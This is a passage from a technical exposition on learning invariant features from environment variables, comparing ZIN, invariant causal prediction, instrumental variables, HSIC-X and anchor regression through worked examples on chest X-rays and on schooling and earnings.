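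A single unexposed feature can undo the benefit of exposing all the others. Suppose splitting by year exposes the marker but not the "for review" stamp, which matches the label 85% of the time in every year. If the signs match the label 75% of the time, ZIN drops the marker but keeps the signs and the stamp. When the signs and the stamp disagree, the stamp is more likely to be right, so the model follows it and still fails at a hospital where the stamp rarely matches the label.

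### What the two conditions guarantee together

Lin and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that ZIN selects exactly the invariant features if preservation, exposure and three further assumptions hold. The classifiers must be flexible enough to come close to the lowest possible loss on any set of features. Each feature must carry information about the label that the others don't. Adding other features to a spurious feature must leave at least a fixed fraction $\delta$ of the penalty it incurs by itself.

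The proof compares the totals in ZIN's objective. A set with a spurious feature pays a penalty of at least $\lambda\delta C$. The invariant features pay none, and their loss is at most $H(Y)$, the loss from guessing. If we ignore the classifiers' approximation error, the invariant features therefore beat every set with a spurious feature once

$$\lambda > \frac{H(Y)}{\delta C}.$$

A set that contains only some of the invariant features has a higher loss than the full set, and a penalty could only increase its total. The value of $\lambda$ also has an upper limit, because real classifiers never quite reach the lowest possible loss and $\lambda$ multiplies the shortfall.

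In the binary example where the spurious feature matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, the formula requires $\lambda$ to exceed 81, but we saw earlier that about 24 is enough. The bound is loose because the proof treats the invariant features as no better than guessing and the spurious ones as perfect predictors.

The assumption about $\delta$ is the most likely to fail. In an extreme case described by Lin and colleagues, an invariant feature determines the label completely. Adding it to a spurious feature then leaves no uncertainty about the label, so the penalty disappears. They expect this to be rare because most labels are noisy. But the assumption also fails in a much more ordinary case, where $Z$ changes only how common the invariant features are.

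Suppose 80% of patients at hospital A and 20% at hospital B have signs of pneumonia. At both hospitals, the label matches the signs 75% of the time and the stamp matches the label 85% of the time, so reports mention pneumonia for 65% of patients at A and 35% at B. Among stamped images, 91.3% of reports are positive at A and 75.3% at B, so the stamp alone looks unstable and incurs a penalty of 0.034 bits. The exposure condition holds. But among stamped images of patients with signs, 94.4% of reports are positive at both hospitals. The signs and the stamp together incur no penalty, and their loss is 0.511 bits, compared with 0.811 for the signs alone. ZIN therefore selects both at every $\lambda$.

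Here the hospital changes who the patients are but not how the stamp comes about. To tell whether a side variable is useful for ZIN, one can check whether the stamp's relation to the label changes with that variable among patients with the same signs.

### How large the change must be

A variable can expose the spurious association weakly or strongly. For example, two datasets might each cover two periods of equal length. In the first dataset, the spurious feature matches the label 80% of the time in the first period and 90% in the second. In the second dataset, the rates are 99.9% and 70%. The feature matches the label about 85% of the time in each dataset as a whole, so it is almost equally useful to ordinary training in both. But splitting by period lowers the entropy of the label given the feature by 0.014 bits in the first dataset and by 0.165 bits in the second.

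For two groups of equal size with an average agreement rate $\bar p$ and a difference $d$ between their rates, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\text{penalty} \approx \frac{d^2}{8 \ln 2 \;\bar p\,(1-\bar p)} .$$

The approximation is too low when a rate is close to 100%, but it shows that halving the difference cuts the penalty to roughly a quarter.

A larger penalty on the spurious feature allows a smaller $\lambda$. If the direct cause matches the label 75% of the time, $\lambda$ must exceed about 24 in the first dataset but only about 2 in the second. A smaller $\lambda$ gives some protection against small violations of preservation. If the label mechanism varies slightly and the direct cause incurs a penalty of 0.01 bits, the penalty adds 0.25 bits to its total at $\lambda=25$ but only 0.03 bits at $\lambda=3$.

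Lin and colleagues varied the degree of exposure in their simulation with a time index, where the invariant feature matched the label 90% of the time throughout. In the four test environments, the spurious feature matched the label 99.9%, 80%, 20% and 10% of the time. The table gives accuracy in the worst of these, along with the entropy gap for a version of the spurious feature without measurement noise:

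| Agreement in first and second half | Entropy gap (bits) | Ordinary training | ZIN | IRM with the true split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% and 70% | 0.165 | 57.3% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 99.9% and 80% | 0.104 | 42.0% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| 99.9% and 90% | 0.048 | 23.4% | 75.9% | 76.5% |

ZIN loses about nine points from the first row to the last. IRM loses about as much with the true split, so ZIN's loss is probably not due to trouble finding the right one. Weaker exposure isn't the only cause, because the average agreement rate also rises from 85% to 95%, which makes the spurious feature a better predictor and harder to discard. This hurts ordinary training far more, so ZIN's advantage over it grows from 28 to 52 points even as exposure weakens.

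EIIL improved from 16.8% in the first row to 53.8% in the last, probably because its reference model is more likely to learn the spurious feature when that feature predicts the label better.

### Merging groups and adding variables

Making a side variable coarser can't violate preservation, but it can remove exposure. Suppose a hospital uses portable scanners more freely at weekends, so that the marker matches the label in 90% of weekday images and 75% of weekend images. The exact date exposes the marker, because dates can be split into weekdays and weekends. The month does not expose it, because the marker matches the label in about 86% of images in every month.

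Peters and colleagues describe merging environments as a trade-off between identifiability and statistical power. A merged environment is a mixture of the original ones, so ICP's guarantee against false causes still holds. Merging either shrinks the set of causes ICP could identify with unlimited data or leaves it unchanged, but it gives each test more data.

Merging groups helps when they have the same relation between the spurious feature and the label. In another version of their map simulation, Lin and colleagues used four blocks with agreement rates of 99.9%, 99.9%, 70% and 70%. IRM, which received all four blocks as separate environments, reached 82.2% accuracy in the worst test environment. ZIN merged the blocks with matching rates by itself and reached 87.2%.

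Splitting too finely can be worse than merging. In *Continuous Invariance Learning*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) divided the 50,000 training images of CMNIST into more and more groups without changing the images. With 1,024 groups of about 49 images each, IRM's test accuracy was 50.4%, no better than guessing. REx, a variant that penalizes differences in loss between groups, reached 51.7%. Accuracy was this low because sampling noise makes the loss in each small group a poor estimate. The sum of the squared errors grows with the square of the number of groups, while the real penalty on the spurious feature grows only in proportion to that number. The paper also proves that REx can prefer the spurious feature with a probability of at least one quarter once the number of groups exceeds a certain multiple of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples.

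Their remedy for a continuous variable such as time is to reverse the prediction. One network predicts the time $t$ from the features $\Phi(X)$, and another predicts it from the features and the label. If $Y \perp t \mid \Phi(X)$, the label doesn't help, and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|t-h(\Phi(X))\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\|t-g(\Phi(X),Y)\|^2 = 0$$

for the best predictors $h$ and $g$. There are many examples of each label even when hardly any two share the same time, so this comparison is less noisy. Accuracy with 1,024 groups was 67.2%, compared with 58.3% for the best alternative. With squared error, however, the comparison involves only average times. It would miss a spurious feature whose agreement rate is high in the middle of the period and equally low at both ends, because the average time would be the same whether or not the feature agreed with the label.

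Practitioners can also combine several side variables. This never harms exposure, since every split by the first variable is still available. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend using as much side information as possible, provided that it satisfies the preservation condition. The variables must satisfy this condition jointly, so checking each one separately isn't enough. For example, in a hospital with a steady flow of patients, the dates of admission and discharge may each carry no information about the report, but together they give the length of the stay, which is a consequence of the report.

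In the smile-detection task, adding side variables improved ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment. With one human annotation, ZIN did no better there than ordinary training, but it reached 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with all seven. IRM reached 75.0% when given gender itself. One of the seven annotations recorded high cheekbones, which a smile may make more visible, so the benefit of better exposure may have outweighed some harm to preservation. The choice of variable also mattered in the land-cover task, where accuracy on test data from Africa was 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with the climate variables.

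### Exposing causes and exposing effects

So far, exposure has meant revealing that spurious features are unstable. ICP also needs the environments to reveal when a set of inputs leaves out a direct cause. Ridham Patel, in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, treats these as two separate conditions, each of which can fail without the other:

- Descendant activation: if a set of inputs contains a descendant of the label, the relation between the set and the label differs between at least two environments.
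- Parent activation: the same is true of every set that omits a direct cause.

Patel proves that if the label mechanism is fixed and both conditions hold, the stable sets are exactly those that contain all direct causes of the label and none of its descendants:

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{inv}} = \{S : \mathrm{PA}(Y) \subseteq S,\; S \cap \mathrm{DE}(Y) = \emptyset\},$$

where $\mathrm{PA}(Y)$ is the set of direct causes and $\mathrm{DE}(Y)$ the set of descendants. There can be many such sets, because adding an input that is neither a cause nor a descendant of the label to the direct causes doesn't affect stability. The direct causes are the smallest stable set and also what all the stable sets have in common. In simulations with eight inputs, three of them direct causes, Patel's test accepted between 92% and 100% of the sets that added one non-descendant to the causes. ZIN's Theorem 2 avoids this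 ambiguity by assuming that every input adds information about the label, which such an input doesn't.

Without descendant activation, some stable sets contain effects of the label. Without parent activation, some omit direct causes. The two failures affect ICP and ZIN differently, because ICP reports what the stable sets share, while ZIN with a large $\lambda$ selects the stable set that predicts best. The table applies this to the signs and the stamp at two hospitals:

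| What differs between the hospitals | Stable sets | ICP reports | ZIN selects if $\lambda$ is large enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the signs are | Signs; signs and stamp | Signs | Signs and stamp |
| How often the stamp matches the label | Empty set; signs | Nothing | Signs |
| Both | Signs | Signs | Signs |

In the first row, the earlier example where ZIN's assumption about $\delta$ failed, descendant activation fails but ICP still gets the right answer. In general, parent activation is enough for ICP, because it ensures that every stable set contains all the direct causes. A variable that changes only the mix of patients can therefore be a good choice for ICP and a bad one for ZIN, and the reverse is true of a variable that changes only the stamp.

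Patel removed parent activation step by step in simulations with 1,000 inputs, four direct causes and five environments. Overlap between the reported and true causes was measured as the number of variables in both sets divided by the number in either. For the rule that reports only the variables common to all accepted sets, the overlap was 0.41 when all four non-baseline environments shifted every direct cause, 0.15 when each cause shifted in only one environment, and 0.03 when none did. The rule reported at most 0.12 false causes per run on average, so its errors were mostly missed causes. These figures are rough, with only eight runs per setting, and the test was only approximately calibrated.

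Shifting every direct cause may not be enough. Suppose radiologists consider both the signs and the patient's temperature, but always report pneumonia when the signs are severe. If nearly all patients at two hospitals have severe signs, a difference in temperature between the hospitals has almost no effect on the reports. Patel therefore adds a condition that such effects don't cancel or disappear, and notes that data can't confirm it.

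### Interventions that identify the causes

Peters and colleagues give more concrete conditions for linear models with Gaussian noise. Their Theorem 2 shows that, with unlimited data, ICP can identify all direct causes from any of three kinds of intervention. The first sets each variable other than the label, one at a time, to a value that differs from its usual mean. The second changes the noise of each of these variables, one at a time. The third needs only two environments, and in one of them the noise of every such variable is multiplied or shifted by its own random amount. Metadata such as a hospital or a year probably comes closest to the third kind, because many things tend to change at once, but the changes may not be independent of one another.

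The requirement about the mean in the first kind of intervention is necessary. Let

$$Y = X_2 + X_3 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_3 = -X_2 + \varepsilon_3,$$

where $X_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$ are independent and have the same distribution with mean zero. Without any intervention, $X_2$ cancels out and $Y = \varepsilon_3 + \varepsilon_Y$. Setting $X_2$ to zero doesn't change this. Setting $X_3$ to zero gives $Y = X_2 + \varepsilon_Y$, which has the same distribution. The label therefore looks the same in all three environments, the empty set passes the test, and ICP reports nothing, even though there was an intervention on each of the two causes. Setting $X_3$ to any other value would have changed the average label.

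Such exact cancellations are unusual, and Peters and colleagues expect that fewer interventions are often enough. Their Theorem 3 shows that, except for special combinations of coefficients, a single intervention can identify all the direct causes. It must act on a "youngest" direct cause, meaning one that doesn't influence any other direct cause, and all the other direct causes must have an arrow to it. An intervention on a descendant of the label can only rule out that descendant as a cause, and an intervention on a variable unrelated to everything else contributes nothing.

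A change in a spurious relation can be real but invisible to a particular criterion. Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, give separate sufficient conditions for ruling out sets that omit causes, sets that add spurious features, and sets that do both. Their condition for added features compares a measure of how much those features reveal about the label. In their model, a spurious feature is $X_j = \alpha_j Y$ plus noise with variance $\sigma_j^2$, with other terms that don't matter here. Observing several such features adds

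$$\sum_j \frac{\alpha_j^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

to the precision (one divided by the variance) with which one can predict the label from its causes, and the condition requires this sum to differ between environments. If one coefficient changes from 1 to −1, the sum stays the same, even though the feature's relation to the label has reversed. A comparison of residual variances would miss this, but a comparison of coefficients would not. The condition for sets that omit a cause and add a spurious feature excludes cases where the addition exactly makes up for the omission.

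### Environment separation

Zhou and colleagues measure exposure with a single number, the environment separation $\gamma$. For given values of the invariant features, they take each spurious feature's average in every environment and find the largest difference between two environments for any one feature. $\gamma$ is the root mean square of this difference over the values of the invariant features. They study a linear model in which each environment $e$ has its own vector of coefficients $\mu^{(e)}$, and the spurious features are

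$$X_s = \mu^{(e)}\, Y + \eta ,$$

where $\eta$ is independent noise. If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant features.

A large $\gamma$ doesn't ensure that the features can be identified, because a combination of features can be stable even when no single feature is. Suppose there are two spurious features, with coefficients $(1, 2)$ in one environment and $(2, 3)$ in another. Both coefficients change, but the second feature minus the first equals $Y$ plus noise in both environments, so a network that learns to subtract them has a stable and informative predictor. In a new environment with coefficients $(3, 1)$, the difference equals $-2Y$ plus noise, and the network's predictions will be badly wrong. The exposure condition allows this because it considers the features one at a time, but the falsity exposure criterion rules it out because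 it covers every function of the spurious features.

A third environment with coefficients $(1, 3)$ solves the problem, because no combination of the two features now has the same nonzero coefficient in every environment. In general, Zhou and colleagues require the differences between the vectors $\mu^{(e)}$ to span all the spurious directions. With $d$ features in total and $k$ invariant dimensions, this takes at least $d-k+1$ environments. The condition is sufficient, but fewer environments may be enough if the spurious features vary in a simple way. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives small examples of the same effect, in which two environments leave two sets of features tied and a third breaks the tie.

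Lin and colleagues give a similar requirement for learning linear combinations of $d$ inputs. A representation of rank $r$ needs more than $d-r+d/r$ groups. With ten inputs and a rank of five, that is at least eight groups, far more than ZIN's default of two.

When the environments do cover all directions, $\gamma$ determines how much data is necessary. Zhou and colleagues show that the critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

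$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. This requires even the least exposed direction to vary by an amount comparable to $\gamma$. Halving the separation then quadruples the number of examples needed, much as halving the difference in agreement rates cuts the entropy gap to about a quarter. Two hospitals with very different routines can therefore be worth more than many similar ones, as long as they expose every spurious direction. Good separation doesn't remove the computational barrier that Zhou and colleagues describe, however. Their hard problems can have well-separated environments, and as few as two of them.

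In their simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised the share from 70% to 100%, and increasing the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold raised it from 75% to 93%. The first gain is by far the largest, although the three aren't directly comparable because their starting points differ.

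The results on photographs are harder to interpret. On pictures of faces, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 82% with "low diversity" to 90% with "high diversity". But Zhou and colleagues created the high-diversity condition by removing the shared spurious bias, and ordinary training improved even more, from 76% to 89%. The pattern was the same on pictures of birds, where IRM's lead over ordinary training shrank from six points to two. These comparisons mainly show that a weaker bias does less damage. On coloured digits, IRM also beat ordinary training by seven points in the worst group when $\gamma$ was zero. In that case the environments carry no information about which feature is spurious, so something other than exposure must account for the difference.

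## How environment variables compare with instrumental variables

The requirement that a side variable have no direct effect on the label also applies to instrumental variables, or instruments, in economics. Economists use an instrument to estimate the effect of a cause $X$ on an outcome $Y$ when an unrecorded variable $H$ influences both. For example, people with more schooling earn more, but part of the difference may come from family advantages that raise both schooling and earnings. Growing up near a college could serve as an instrument because it makes schooling easier to get and arguably has little else to do with earnings. Suppose people who grew up near a college have one more year of schooling on average and earn 10% more. If the two groups have the same family advantages on average, the extra year must account for the 10%.

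A variable $Z$ is an instrument if it meets three conditions:

- Relevance: $Z$ is associated with $X$.
- Exclusion: $Z$ affects $Y$ only through $X$.
- Independence: $Z$ and $Y$ have no hidden common cause.

An instrument with a few distinct values divides the data into groups, and Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, point out that these groups can be thought of as environments. A good instrument can still be a bad environment label, because the two sets of conditions match only in part:

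| Condition on an instrument | Counterpart for an environment label | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Exposure: $Z$ changes how the spurious features relate to the label | Relevance concerns causes, exposure concerns spurious features |
| Exclusion | No direct effect of $Z$ on the label, which preservation requires | None, if $X$ contains the same variables |
| Independence | No hidden common cause of $Z$ and the label, which preservation also requires | Preservation can also fail because $X$ and the label have a hidden common cause |

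$Z$ does not have to cause anything to serve as an environment label or an instrument. In the example with a polluted and a clean district, the hospital was associated with the signs of pneumonia only because both depended on the district. The hospital would still be an instrument for the effect of the signs on the report.

### Hidden common causes of input and label

Let $E$ be 1 for people who grew up near a college and 0 for the others. In arbitrary units, let schooling and earnings be

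$$X = E + H + N, \qquad Y = X + H,$$

where $H$ stands for family advantages and $N$ for other influences on schooling. Both are standard normal, independent of each other and of $E$. The true effect of schooling on earnings is 1.

The instrument finds this effect by dividing the difference in average earnings by the difference in average schooling:

$$\frac{E[Y \mid E=1] - E[Y \mid E=0]}{E[X \mid E=1] - E[X \mid E=0]} = \frac{1}{1} = 1.$$

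$H$ has the same average in both groups, so it cancels.

A regression of earnings on schooling within one group gives a slope of $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)/\mathrm{Var}(X) = 3/2$. The slope is too steep because schooling also carries information about family advantages. $H$ and $N$ contribute equally to the variation in schooling within a group, so the best guess of $H$ is $(X-E)/2$, and

$$E[Y \mid X, E] = X + \frac{X-E}{2} = 1.5X - 0.5E.$$

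The intercept is 0 for people who grew up far from a college and $-0.5$ for those who grew up near one. Among people with the same schooling, those who grew up far away earn 0.5 more on average because they tend to have had more family advantages, which made up for the distance. The preservation condition fails because schooling is a collider between $E$ and $H$, even though $E$ is a valid instrument and schooling is the only recorded cause of earnings.

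ICP rejects schooling because of the different intercepts. It also rejects the empty set, because average earnings differ between the groups, so it reports no causes. ZIN can do worse if there is a spurious feature. Let $S$ be the value of a person's house, which equals earnings plus standard normal noise. With half of the people in each group, linear models and squared error as the loss, we get:

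| Features the model uses | Loss, shared model | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.250 | 0.250 |
| $X$, schooling | 0.556 | 0.056 |
| $S$, house value | 0.840 | 0.007 |
| Both | 0.357 | 0.024 |

Schooling alone has a higher loss and a higher penalty than both features together, so ZIN never selects schooling alone. ZIN uses both features when $\lambda$ is below about 28. At higher $\lambda$, it drops schooling, the cause of the label, and keeps only the house value, a consequence of the label, even though the method is meant to remove consequences.

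The slope of 1 is the true effect of schooling, meaning the gain in earnings if a policy gives someone an extra year. The slope of 1.5 better predicts the earnings of people who chose their own schooling, with an average squared error of 0.5 within each group, compared with 1 for the true effect. The distribution of the residual $Y - X$, which equals $H$, is stable across the groups, but the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ is not.

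### Relevance is not exposure

An economist chooses the cause $X$ in advance, so an instrument doesn't need to reveal anything about spurious features. It may still do so, because shifting the causes of a label usually changes how common each label is. This is why the "for review" stamp looked unstable by itself when only the patient mix differed between hospitals, although it looked stable when combined with the signs.

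The same happens in the linear case. Remove the family advantages from the schooling example. Let $X = E + N$ and $Y = X + M$, and let the house value again be $S = Y$ plus noise, with all noise terms standard normal. Regressing earnings on house value gives a slope of 2/3 in both groups but an intercept of $E/3$, so house value alone fails the test of stability. Regressing on both inputs gives

$$E[Y \mid X, S, E] = \frac{X+S}{2}$$

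in both groups. The squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for schooling alone. In the graph $Z \to X_v \to Y \to X_s$, fixing $X_v$ blocks every path from $Z$ to the label and the spurious feature, so the pair is stable for any variable that acts only on $X_v$.

A good instrument can therefore satisfy the exposure condition without leading ZIN to drop the spurious feature. ZIN can use a scanner setting that changes only the marker on an X-ray, but that setting has no relevance as an instrument, and the ratio of differences would be zero divided by zero.

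### ICP with hidden variables

Peters and colleagues adapted ICP to allow hidden common causes. The adapted version still requires that some coefficients $\beta$ give residuals $Y - X\beta$ with the same distribution in every environment, but the residuals no longer have to be independent of the inputs. In the schooling example, the average of $Y - \beta X$ is $(1-\beta)E$, which varies with $E$ unless $\beta = 1$, so only the true effect passes.

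This version provably keeps ICP's guarantee against false causes if the label $Y$ is a linear function of its causes plus a term that depends on hidden variables and noise, and the environment is independent of both. The inputs $X$ may depend on the label, and feedback between them is allowed. Two-stage least squares, the standard method for instruments, is more restrictive. It predicts $X$ from the instrument and then regresses $Y$ on the predictions. To identify the effect, it requires that the label not influence the inputs and that the average of $X$ differ between the instrument's values. With a binary instrument, it can also identify the effect of only one cause. For example, if growing up near a college changes average schooling by 1, average work experience by 2 and average earnings by 5, then the effects $\beta_1$ of schooling and $\beta_2$ of experience on earnings must satisfy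 $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 5$, which has infinitely many solutions.

The whole distribution of the residual contains more information than its average. Suppose that in one of two environments the causes receive extra random variation $W$, with mean zero and independent of everything else. No average changes. If $\beta^*$ contains the true effects, a different choice $\beta$ adds $W(\beta^* - \beta)$ to the residual in that environment, which raises its variance by

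$$(\beta^* - \beta)^{\top}\, \Sigma_W\, (\beta^* - \beta),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance matrix of $W$. If $W$ varies in every direction, this is zero only for $\beta = \beta^*$. A single binary variable can therefore identify any number of effects without shifting a mean, which is Proposition 3 of Peters and colleagues.

With hidden common causes, ordinary regression no longer gives the right coefficients, so Peters and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values in the general case. The practical difficulty is the amount of computation, since five inputs with 100 values per coefficient give ten billion combinations.

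According to Heinze-Deml and colleagues, the two methods also differ in purpose. An analyst with an instrument usually assumes that the causal graph is known and wants to estimate the strength of an effect, while ICP also looks for the causes. They too note that one environmental variable can sometimes identify several effects, whereas instrumental variable regression needs at least as many instruments as causes. However, instruments can correct for hidden common causes whose influence is, for example, linear, while ordinary ICP may report no causes.

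### Weak variables and a study of college degrees

Analysts who use an instrument normally check that it is strong enough, because a weak one magnifies any other flaw. Suppose the true effect of schooling on earnings is 1, and growing up near a college raises schooling by $\pi$ but also has a small direct effect $c$ on earnings, which violates exclusion. The ratio of differences is then $1 + c/\pi$. With $c = 0.1$, this ratio is 1.1 if $\pi = 1$ and 2 if $\pi = 0.1$. The estimate of 2 is further from the true effect than the slope of 1.5 from ordinary regression.

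Both Peters et al. and Heinze-Deml et al. say that ICP needs no such check. If $Z$ barely affects the inputs, the environments are nearly alike and many sets of inputs pass the invariance test. The confidence intervals then widen, and ICP reports few causes or none. A weak variable therefore reduces power but does not by itself produce false causes.

Peters and colleagues also applied ICP to education data that resemble the schooling example, covering 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools. The 13 attributes include gender, race, achievement test scores, family income and whether the parents had college degrees. The label was whether the pupil later earned at least a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into two environments at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, which was 10 miles. They used an approximate test based on logistic regression, without the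 adaptation to hidden variables.

Of the 8,192 possible sets of inputs, 1,565 passed. The empty set failed because degrees were more common in one group than in the other. Only two of the 90% confidence intervals excluded zero. A higher test score raised the probability of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it.

These findings are plausible, but the choice of environment is open to doubt. Peters and colleagues argue that distance precedes the degree in time, and they assume that it has no direct influence on it. Yet distance to a college is useful as an instrument for earnings because it affects how much schooling people get, and schooling is the label in this study. If distance makes a degree harder to obtain for pupils with the same scores and family background, it acts directly on the label and the preservation condition fails. A family that values education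 may also choose to live near a college, which would make that attitude a hidden common cause. With enough data, either problem should lead ICP to reject all sets. Because so many sets passed, it seems that the violation is small or the test is too weak to detect it, but the results don't show which. Peters and colleagues present the study only as an example of a possible application, since the true causes are unknown.

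### Instruments that change more than the mean

Peters and colleagues didn't provide a practical way to test the whole distribution of the residual. Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Independent Instruments*, developed one. Classical instrumental variable methods look for a function $f$ with

$$E\big[\eta(Z)\,(Y - f(X))\big] = 0,$$

where $\eta$ is a function chosen by the analyst. This concerns only how the average residual varies with $Z$. The usual argument for an instrument, that it has no direct effect on the outcome and no hidden cause in common with it, supports the stronger requirement $Z \perp Y - f(X)$.

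One of their examples shows the benefit. Let

$$X = ZU + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + U + \varepsilon_Y,$$

with all variables on the right, other than $X$, independent and standard normal, and $U$ unrecorded. The average of $X$ is zero for every $Z$, so the classical condition holds for every slope. But if we subtract $\theta X$ from $Y$, the variance of the result at $Z=z$ is

$$\big(1 + (1-\theta)z\big)^2 + (1-\theta)^2 + 1.$$

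With $\theta = 0.5$, this is 3.5 at $z=1$ and 1.5 at $z=-1$. It is the same for all $z$ only if $\theta = 1$, the true effect. For similar reasons, a binary instrument can sometimes identify a curved relation with more than two parameters, which is impossible with averages alone.

HSIC-X adjusts $f$ by gradient descent to minimise a measure of dependence between the residuals and $Z$. The search can end in a poor local solution, so HSIC-X tests whether the residuals are independent of $Z$ and restarts from random values if they aren't. In simulations with 1,000 observations where the instrument changed only the variance of $X$, two-stage least squares did worse than ordinary regression, and HSIC-X did substantially better than both.

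Saengkyongam and colleagues also returned to a well-known study of schooling and wages by the economist David Card, with data on 3,010 young men. The instrument is whether they grew up near a four-year college, and the analysis adjusts for experience, race and region. The estimates are effects of one more year of education on the logarithm of the wage, so 0.072 means about 7.5% more:

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
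|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.072 | 0.065 to 0.079 |
| Two-stage least squares | 0.142 | 0.050 to 0.273 |
| HSIC-X | 0.160 | 0.097 to 0.208 |

Only the HSIC-X interval excludes the ordinary regression estimate. However, this narrower interval depends on a stronger assumption, because the model gives everyone the same benefit from a year of schooling. If the benefit varies between people, the spread of the residuals depends on how much schooling people have, and therefore on the instrument, even at the correct average effect. Both instrument-based estimates are also higher than the regression estimate, even though family advantages that raise both schooling and wages would make the regression estimate too high. If growing up near a college directly raises wages, the instrument-based estimates would be too high, and a more precise method doesn't rule that out.

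The independence requirement is also useful for prediction. If a predictor's residuals are independent of $Z$, its expected loss stays the same when the distribution of $Z$ changes, as long as no new values of $Z$ appear (Theorem 4.1). The guarantee covers a different mix of the hospitals in the training data, but not a new hospital. When many functions meet the requirement, a variant of HSIC-X searches for the one that predicts best, which may not describe a causal effect.

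Cherodian and Tchuente (2026), in *Distributional Instruments*, call variables like the ones in these examples purely distributional instruments, meaning that they change the distribution of $X$ but not its mean. They have in mind policies such as Medicare Part D, which extended prescription drug coverage for older Americans in 2006. The policy made very large medical bills less common and changed the average measure of financial risk much less.

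Their simplest example is $X = \sigma(Z)U$, where $U$ is standard normal and $\sigma$ is 1 in one group and 2 in the other. The effect of $X$ can still be found by comparing people who have the same rank within their own group. Someone with $X=1$ in the first group and someone with $X=2$ in the second are both at the 84th percentile, so both have $U=1$. If all hidden influences on $X$ are summed up in $U$, and the instrument is independent of the hidden variables, a difference in average outcome between people like these two is due to $X$. The same idea explains the unstable intercept in the schooling example. There,

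$$1.5X - 0.5E = 1 \cdot X + 0.5\,(X - E),$$

and $X-E$ determines a person's rank within the group. Once the model includes it, the coefficient on schooling is the true effect.

The estimator that Cherodian and Tchuente recommend for linear models works differently and has a narrower reach. It predicts several quantiles of $X$ from $Z$, combines them into the best predictor of $X$, and uses that as an ordinary instrument. The result is a function $h(Z)$, and

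$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, h(Z)) = \mathrm{Cov}(E[X \mid Z], h(Z)),$$

which is zero for every $h$ if the mean of $X$ doesn't change. Cherodian and Tchuente concede that their instrument vanishes when only the variance shifts, but elsewhere suggest that it can work with a constant mean, which this identity rules out. It may still help when the mean shifts in a way that a simple first-stage regression describes poorly. In their data on older Americans, it gave narrower confidence intervals where the usual first stage was weak, and the estimates linked higher financial risk to worse mental health.

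### Anchor regression

An exact causal effect is often a cautious basis for prediction, because it ignores what the inputs reveal about hidden variables. In the schooling example, it doubled the squared error within each group. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, offer a compromise between ordinary regression and instruments. They call the side variable the anchor, $A$, and choose the coefficients

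$$b^{\gamma} = \arg\min_b\; E\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y - X^{\top}b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\, E\big[\big(P_A(Y - X^{\top}b)\big)^2\big],$$

where all variables have mean zero and $\gamma$ is a weight, unrelated to the environment separation above. If $A$ is a hospital, $P_A$ replaces each residual with the average residual at that hospital, and $\mathrm{Id}-P_A$ keeps the deviation from this average. The first term is therefore the error within hospitals and the second is the error in the hospital averages.

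With $\gamma=0$, the method uses only variation within hospitals, which is the same as adjusting for the hospital (partialling it out). With $\gamma=1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the coefficients approach those of two-stage least squares, if these are unique. To compute the coefficients, one multiplies each hospital's averages of $X$ and $Y$ by $\sqrt{\gamma}$, leaves the deviations from the averages unchanged, and runs an ordinary regression on the result.

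In an example that Rothenhäusler and colleagues use, $A$ is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, and

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where $H$ and both noise terms are standard normal. The slope is $1 + 2/(2+\gamma)$. The table shows the squared error in new data in which a fixed shift replaces $A$:

| Method | $\gamma$ | Slope | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 4 |
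|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out | 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 19.00 |
| Least squares | 1 | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression | 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| Instrumental variables | $\infty$ | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal slope of 1 has the same error under any shift, but anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ has a lower error until the shift exceeds about 3.5.

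Theorem 1 of Rothenhäusler and colleagues makes this precise. For linear models, the quantity that anchor regression minimises equals the worst squared error over all shifts up to a certain size. In the example, the limit is $\sqrt{\gamma}$, or about 2.24 for $\gamma=5$. The worst error in that range is 4.43, compared with 5.44 for least squares and 5 for the causal slope. In general, the shifts must satisfy

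$$v v^{\top} \preceq \gamma\, M\, E[AA^{\top}]\, M^{\top}.$$

Here $v$ lists how far each variable moves, and the matrix $M$ describes how the anchor moves each variable in the training data. The symbol $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. The guarantee therefore covers shifts in directions that the anchor already moves the data, and $\gamma$ sets how much larger those shifts may be than in the training data.

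Nothing in this result requires the anchor to act only on the inputs. If it also affects the label or a hidden variable, $M$ includes those effects and the guarantee extends to more of the same. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, accordingly write the anchor into the equation for the label itself. Suppose one hospital sees more severe cases and also tells its radiologists to report more of them. In a simple version,

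$$X = A + N, \qquad Y = X + A + M_Y,$$

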